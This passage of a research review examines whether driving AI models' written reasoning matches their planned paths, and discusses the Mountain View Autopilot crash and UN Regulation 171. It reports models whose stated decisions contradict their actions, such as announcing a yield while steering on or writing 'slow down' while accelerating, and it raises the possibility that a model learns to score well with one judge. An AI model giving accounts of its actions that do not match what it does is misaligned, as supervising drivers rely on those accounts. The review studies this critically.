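Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and driving as weak, partly because the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, because no single sentence should matter as much as seeing the road. A better standard would be how far the path should move if the model followed the new text. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in six seconds, but if it brakes at 3 m/s² it stops after 32 metres. Reversing a decision to stop should therefore move the end of the path by about 50 metres, while reversing a small sideways adjustment might move it by one or two. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the endpoint by about 2.1 metres on average. The model would be following the text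 almost fully if most of the edits concerned small sideways moves, but hardly at all if most concerned stopping. Separate results for each kind of decision would show which is the case.

The distance also doesn't show whether the path changed in the direction the new text called for. For example, a model that swerved left whenever its text didn't match the images would count as sensitive to meaning.

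In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) also gave models contradictory reasons and found that the paths stayed nearly identical, with no measurable effect in Alpamayo-1.5. This conflicts with Manalu and colleagues' result, possibly because the two studies used different data. Chembu and colleagues built their benchmark on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, while Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo on NVIDIA's own recordings, which match the input it expects. It is uncertain whether editing Alpamayo-1.5's reasons changes its driving at all until someone runs both tests on the same scenes.

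In some models, the design shows whether the reasoning text can affect the planned path. Manalu and colleagues left out OmniDrive because its planning component does not receive the reasoning text. Its explanations may be sensible, but they cannot cause the path. They also review work by Song and colleagues, who trained their own driving models with and without reasoning. Planning stayed strong without it, and Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product, not a cause.

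### Saying right and going left

Manalu and colleagues also ran a simpler check that involved no editing. For scenes where a model's text output described an upcoming move to the left or right, they looked at which side its planned path ended on.

AutoVLA's path matched what it wrote in 187 of 202 scenes in one set and 66 of 74 in the other. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to move right around a stopped truck. When the researchers erased the truck from the images, the model wrote that it would move left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

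The measure may be unfair to Alpamayo, which did badly on it. NVIDIA's labels include many "nudges", small sideways moves within a lane or briefly over its edge, after which the car returns to its lane. A car that nudges right around an obstacle may be back in the middle of the lane six seconds later. If the road bends left, the car will end up left of its initial heading even after a correct nudge to the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions, where the endpoint shows the direction. A fairer test for Alpamayo would measure the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane.

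AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction about nine times out of ten, but changing the decision in its text had little effect on the path. Agreement between the text and the driving therefore doesn't show that the text determines the driving. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so when the instruction is to turn left, the model can write "left" and steer left without either causing the other. A supervising driver could still use the text to predict the turn. The driver would go wrong only in trusting the stated reason, for example by assuming that the car would not have waited without the pedestrian mentioned in its explanation.

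The results were more encouraging when Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had named as relevant, such as a truck or a pedestrian, from real camera images. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA, and none of the models went on citing the missing object. The models' text therefore depends on what the cameras show, at least for objects. The path did not always follow the new text, but they do not report how often this happened.

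### Knowing which things matter

An explanation can name a real object that played no part in the decision. Chembu and colleagues give the example of a car driving through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and another car stands parked on the right. The light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian is dormant because the car should act differently if they step into the road. The parked car is a distractor. A driver would want to hear about the light, and perhaps the pedestrian, but a sentence about the parked car would sound informative without explaining the decision.

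Their benchmark tests whether models can tell these apart, with 7,285 questions on 850 real scenes. Of the ten driving models and three general-purpose models tested, the best answered 70.6% correctly. Four scored below the 46% or so expected from guessing, given that most questions have two possible answers and the rest have four. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models that shared their language component, so training a model to drive seems to have weakened its ability to reason about causes.

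The benchmark also includes 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as the same junction with a red light. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan better paths for these scenes. Some overreacted to the change, and others planned the same path as before. But with only ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate link. It also uses each model's overall score, which does not show whether the model's explanation of a particular stop is true.

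The benchmark's answers involve judgement. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, first drafted the causes in each scene, and human reviewers changed at least one item in 46% of the usable scenes. The review makes the benchmark more reliable, but it also shows that a fluent model often gets the causes wrong on a first attempt.

### Training for faithful reasons

Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, first checked whether a model that drives better also gives better reasons. An annotator compared the reasons that Alpamayo gave for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often planned better paths even when its reasons had not changed or the annotator preferred the earlier ones. The model can apparently learn to drive better without giving better reasons.

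They then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies. It checks five links in a written explanation: whether the description fits the scene, whether the reason follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the reason, and whether the path fits both the decision and the reason. They used its output as a reward when training their own driving model. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, which none of the versions had seen in training.

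| Training | Path fits the stated reason | All five links hold | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.2% | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Rewards for the path | 59.1% | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Rewards for the path and for matching an expert's reasoning | 64.8% | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Rewards for the path and for Pinocchio's checks | 71.1% | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's checks made the explanations more consistent but the paths slightly less accurate. Even in the best version, almost three in ten paths did not fit the reason given for them.

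The gain may be partly an artefact of the judging. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the examples that Pinocchio learned from and also judged the final results, so a driving model trained this way could learn to score well with Gemini in particular. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87–95% of examples, depending on the link, so its judgements are not arbitrary. Still, new human judgements of the final models would be more convincing.

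Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A model can write a coherent explanation and still compute the path without using it, as AutoVLA seems to do. Applying the edits from Manalu and colleagues to the model trained with Pinocchio would show whether its path now depends on its explanation.

For the hardest test, Gemini was used to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. A model passed if its reasoning and its path both responded to the hazard and were consistent with each other. The model trained with Pinocchio passed in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. These percentages correspond to only five scenes and three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. None of the models had trained on artificial images,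 so the low scores may exaggerate how badly they would do with real hazards.

In one of these scenes, two models' explanations did not match their planned paths, the failure that would matter most to a supervising driver. With a cyclist added to the road, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but planned a path that steered without slowing down. A model trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. A driver who read either message would have reason to wait for the car to brake, though neither plan included braking.

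An agent could catch this contradiction by comparing the stated decision with the planned speed before showing the message. Foutter and colleagues cite recent work on discarding planned actions that conflict with the model's own text. Such a filter would stop a car from announcing that it will yield while it accelerates, but it would miss a wrong reason for braking if the car brakes as announced.

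## What public roads and crash investigations show

On the test track, CW-Net's display showed a professional safety driver that the planner was ignoring a cyclist. In the best-documented public-road crash of a car under supervised automation, the driver already knew that his car sometimes steered wrongly at that spot. He had a game open on his phone when it did so again.

### Real traffic with a person at the wheel

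In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers out in real cars and showed them explanations in mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real surroundings. A human driver played the part of the automation, and the passengers stood in for users of a Level 4 or 5 car. The explanations showed what the car had detected (perception), what it was treating as important (attention), or both. They appeared either constantly or only in risky situations.

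Displaying what the car detected improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. This fits a passenger's complaint in the When2Talk experiment that silence removes evidence of what the car has detected.

The result on timing is less definite. Kim and colleagues conclude that a system could use an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly for passengers who feel overwhelmed. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite the study for the stronger claim that users prefer explanations in risky situations to constant explanations.

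Real roads add motion, glare and the possibility of a collision, all of which could change how safe an explanation makes people feel, but researchers can't control events as they can in a simulator. Because a person did the braking in this study, no display could show the car's real reason for it. A competent driver also rarely makes the mistakes that would reveal whether the passengers' higher trust was calibrated.

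*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites further studies in real vehicles, including one by Flohr and colleagues, to support showing what the car has detected and where it plans to go. It also cites a comparison by Colley and colleagues in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

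Drivers may be less welcoming of display graphics than passengers are, because they have to see the road through them. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) is an on-road study of head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. In its questionnaire, 80% of participants said they would not consider such a display safe to use while driving, and 48% said they had felt aware of their surroundings only "sometimes". These are opinions, but they suggest that a display passengers find effortless may not suit a supervising driver.

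### Six seconds in Mountain View

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). A software engineer was driving to work in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. The car steered into the triangle of pavement where an exit lane split off to the left and hit a concrete barrier whose crash cushion had been out of order for 11 days.

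The sequence comes from the car's records. The entry at 3.5 seconds comes from GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, an article on the investigation, and the distance in that entry is an estimate based on the other figures.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the crash cushion | What the car was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | – | Following another vehicle, about 25 m behind it, at 103–106 km/h |
| 5.9 | 171 m | Beginning to steer left, towards the gore |
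| 3.9 | 114 m | Fully inside the gore; no longer detecting a vehicle ahead; beginning to accelerate from 100 km/h towards its set speed of 121 km/h |
| 3.5 | About 100 m | Tracking both painted edges of the gore, the right one with high confidence |
| 0 | 0 m | Hitting the crash cushion at 114 km/h |

The car gave no visual, audible or haptic warning during these seconds. Its forward collision warning, designed to recognise vehicles, did not detect the crash cushion, and its emergency braking did not activate. The driver did not brake or steer.

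Autopilot's messages and manual had given the driver plenty of general information, but they did not explain particular movements of the car. Before first use, the screen described the steering function as unfinished "Beta" software and advised against using it where lane markings were absent, faded or ambiguous. Each time he activated it, a reminder appeared to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations. If the system lacked adequate sensor data, it could display a message that steering was temporarily unavailable.

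The system also monitored the driver by measuring the turning force his hands applied to the wheel. On this drive, it displayed two requests to put his hands back on the wheel and followed one of them with a sound, but it gave no alerts in the last 15 minutes. During the final minute, it detected no force 43% of the time.

If the car could brake at 6 m/s², the driver could have stopped short of the barrier by braking within about 3.5 seconds of the first steering movement. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the systematic review would have left him less than a second to spare. Once the car was fully inside the gore, he had only about 1.5 seconds to start braking. Steering back early would have taken less room than braking, and he had steered back before.

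### A driver who already knew

The driver's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered towards the gore many times. Four days before the crash, the driver texted the friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The car's records contain two similar incidents on his morning commute, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times, the car steered left and he corrected it within two seconds.

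He knew where the agent failed and what it did there, so his mental model was accurate in the most important respect. An explanation after the February incident might have added the cause, such as faded markings or low sun, and helped him predict which mornings were risky. But the NTSB could not establish the exact cause even with the car's records. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had found a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both.

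In the two earlier incidents, in February and March, the same car made a similar error, but the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel, which it did not do in the seconds before the crash. Three incidents can't prove that his hands made the difference, because a driver who is holding the wheel is probably also watching the road. The earlier two do show that he could correct this kind of error quickly without any explanation.

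### What investigators mean by over-reliance

The NTSB found that the crash happened because Autopilot steered the car into the gore area and the driver did not respond. It says the driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the game, and over-reliance on Autopilot. It also cites the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

The evidence for distraction is fairly strong. The game was the frontmost application on his phone, and the phone's data use in the last 11.5 minutes matched online play. Logs also showed the game active on each of the previous four mornings while he drove to work with Autopilot on. The logs could not show whether he was holding the phone when he crashed, and his wife told investigators that he never played while driving.

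Over-reliance is harder to establish, because investigators have to infer it from what a driver did. In this case, it describes a habit of not watching, which can persist even when a driver's beliefs about the car are accurate. The driver had complained about that same gore, yet he seems to have left the car to drive through it unwatched. If a researcher had asked him that week whether he trusted Autopilot at the interchange, he might well have said no, and his answer would have looked like calibrated trust.

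The same report reviews three other crashes with Autopilot switched on: in Williston, Florida (2016), Culver City, California (2018), and Delray Beach, Florida (2019). The NTSB cited inattention and over-reliance in all three. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting drivers disengage from the driving task. In Williston and Delray Beach, the cars drove under semitrailers crossing the road, and both car drivers died.

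In Culver City, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck, and the Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at 50 km/h. The collision warning sounded when the car was about 7 metres away, 0.49 seconds before impact, which left far too little time for a driver to act on any warning, however it was worded.

### What the car could have explained

At Mountain View, the agent was tracking the edges of the gore as if they were lane edges. A situation-based explanation might have been "Lane clear, speeding up", which would have been faithful to the agent's perception but wrong about the road. A driver watching the road could have seen the mistake at once, but one looking at a phone might have found the message reassuring.

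An uncertainty symbol, which improved safety margins in a simulator, might not have appeared in time either, because the agent had high confidence in the right-hand line 3.5 seconds before impact. If the engineers' guess is right, its confidence may have dipped when it lost the lane about two seconds before that, and an alert then would have been more useful than any later explanation. Tesla has since added an immediate hands-on alert for some situations with unusual or missing lane lines. The NTSB considers it unknown whether the software changes would have prevented the crash.

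In both the Mountain View and Culver City crashes, the agent had information that it no longer had a vehicle to follow and was accelerating. It would not have needed to recognise a barrier or a fire truck to say "Speeding up", which might have made the driver look up. But cars accelerate safely in this situation many times on an ordinary commute, so drivers could soon learn to ignore the announcement.

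A driver who isn't looking won't notice a picture or a line of text until something else attracts their attention. Sound can attract it, but there is little time for a spoken sentence. The NTSB cites an analysis by the regulator NHTSA in which most crash events left the driver less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. In another NHTSA study, alerts that used two senses, such as sight and hearing, were better than single-sense alerts at getting drivers to take back control after an unexpected lane change. That study tested alerts rather than explanations, and neither it nor the crash records show that adding a reason would have saved anyone.

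### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Where it applies, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, limits carmakers' freedom to decide what a Level 2 car communicates. It sets conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems", its name for Level 2 systems. The original text came into force on 22 September 2024.

| Information for the driver | Requirement in the original text |
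|---|---|
| Whether the system is active or on stand-by | Must show |
| A manoeuvre in progress | Must show |
| A manoeuvre the system proposes or intends | Must show; where possible at least 3 seconds ahead if the system initiates it |
| The speed limit the system has determined | Must show continuously |
| System limits and failures | Must report those the system detects |
| A lane change the system has suppressed | Must report by a visual signal plus sound or vibration |
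| The reason for a manoeuvre | Not on the list of required information |
| Detected road users and the planned path | Not on the list of required information |

The system may propose a manoeuvre only if there is "a justifiable reason", and once the driver confirms, it may begin only if that reason still exists. It need not give the driver the reason. In Kridalukmana's overtaking case, a compliant car would have to report that it had suppressed the lane change but would not have to explain why.

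Some requirements would still let drivers catch errors. For instance, a driver could notice an outdated speed limit in the car's map by comparing the displayed limit with the road sign. The Regulation also requires messages that encourage drivers to understand what the system intends to do. Drawing the planned path would be one way to do this, but manufacturers can choose the method.

The requirements are weakest when the system fails without detecting it. The system must notify the driver immediately when it identifies that it has exceeded its limits. For limits it can't detect, manufacturers need only document them and satisfy the approval authority that they don't make the system unsafe. Manufacturers must also give drivers free, non-technical information about the system's capabilities and limits. None of these requirements would alert a driver at the moment the car mistakes a gore for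 a lane.

### Watching whether the driver is watching

The Regulation covers driver monitoring in more detail than explanations of the car's behavior. The system must track the driver's hands and gaze and react much sooner than the Model X did in 2018.

| System or rule | Longest time hands can be off before the first alert |
|---|---|
| Model X on the road at Mountain View, 2018 | 3 minutes |
| Tesla after later updates, as of 2020 | 60 seconds at 40 km/h, 10 seconds at 145 km/h |
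| Earlier UN rule for lane-keeping systems | 15 seconds |
| Regulation 171, original text | 5 seconds, or up to 10 if the system confirms that the driver is not visually disengaged |

A driver who looks away for 5 seconds must also get a request to look back, and a stronger one within 3 more seconds. In the Mountain View crash, the system stopped detecting the driver's hands about 6 seconds before impact, so the hands-on request due after 5 seconds would have come too late. If he had already been looking at his phone for 8 seconds when the car began to steer left, the stronger request to look up would have come at that moment. If he had looked down only when the steering began, the first request would have come less than a second before impact. Several earlier requests during the drive might also have changed what he was doing, but that is speculation.

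Under the gaze rule, the dashboard and instrument panel do not count as places a driver needs to look, so a driver who spends 5 seconds reading an explanation there should get a request to look at the road. This favours symbols and very short messages. Moving the text onto the windscreen might avoid the alert without restoring attention to the traffic. According to the Regulation, monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

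The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists documents from April and May 2026 that refer to two later series of amendments. Under one proposal, systems would not have to ask drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. Drivers could then take their hands off the wheel on roads much like the one at Mountain View, and their safety would depend more on gaze monitoring.

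### Supervisors who are not in the car

When a driverless car's software can't determine how to proceed, it may send a request for help to a person at a remote centre. That supervisor sees only what the car transmits. If the car sends a description such as "Lane blocked by a parked vehicle" without camera images, the supervisor can't check whether the vehicle is parked or waiting at a light. If the car has already stopped safely, the supervisor has more time to read a full explanation than a driver has at a junction.

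The experiments with drivers and passengers don't measure whether explanations improve remote supervisors' decisions. A useful test would show supervisors the same images with a correct explanation, a wrong one or none, and count how often they approve an unsafe manoeuvre.

### Why crash records can't settle the question

None of these road studies or investigations links explanations to the number of crashes or takeovers. An investigation starts from a crash, so it leaves out the drivers who noticed the same error and corrected it. The driver at Mountain View did so at least twice, and those incidents are known only because he later crashed. Even if none of the crashed cars had given an explanation, the cars that avoided crashing might not have given one either.

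Comparing cars before and after a software update doesn't solve this. Tesla's updates after the Mountain View crash changed the vision software, the timing of hands-off alerts and the collision warning, so a fall in crashes could have come from any of these changes. Updates also leave few cars on the old software for comparison. A year after the crash, 99.8% of Tesla's US fleet had the version that the driver's car had repeatedly failed to download.

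A manufacturer could give a new explanation display to a random half of its cars and keep the driving software the same in all of them. Because crashes are rare, researchers would first compare how quickly drivers correct the agent's errors. Records from the Mountain View crash investigation were detailed enough to show a correction within two seconds. But the NTSB found in 2020 that manufacturers gave only limited access to such data, and that most cars' standard crash recorders did not store whether partial automation was on. To study explanations, researchers would also need a record of what the display showed and whether the driver was looking at it.
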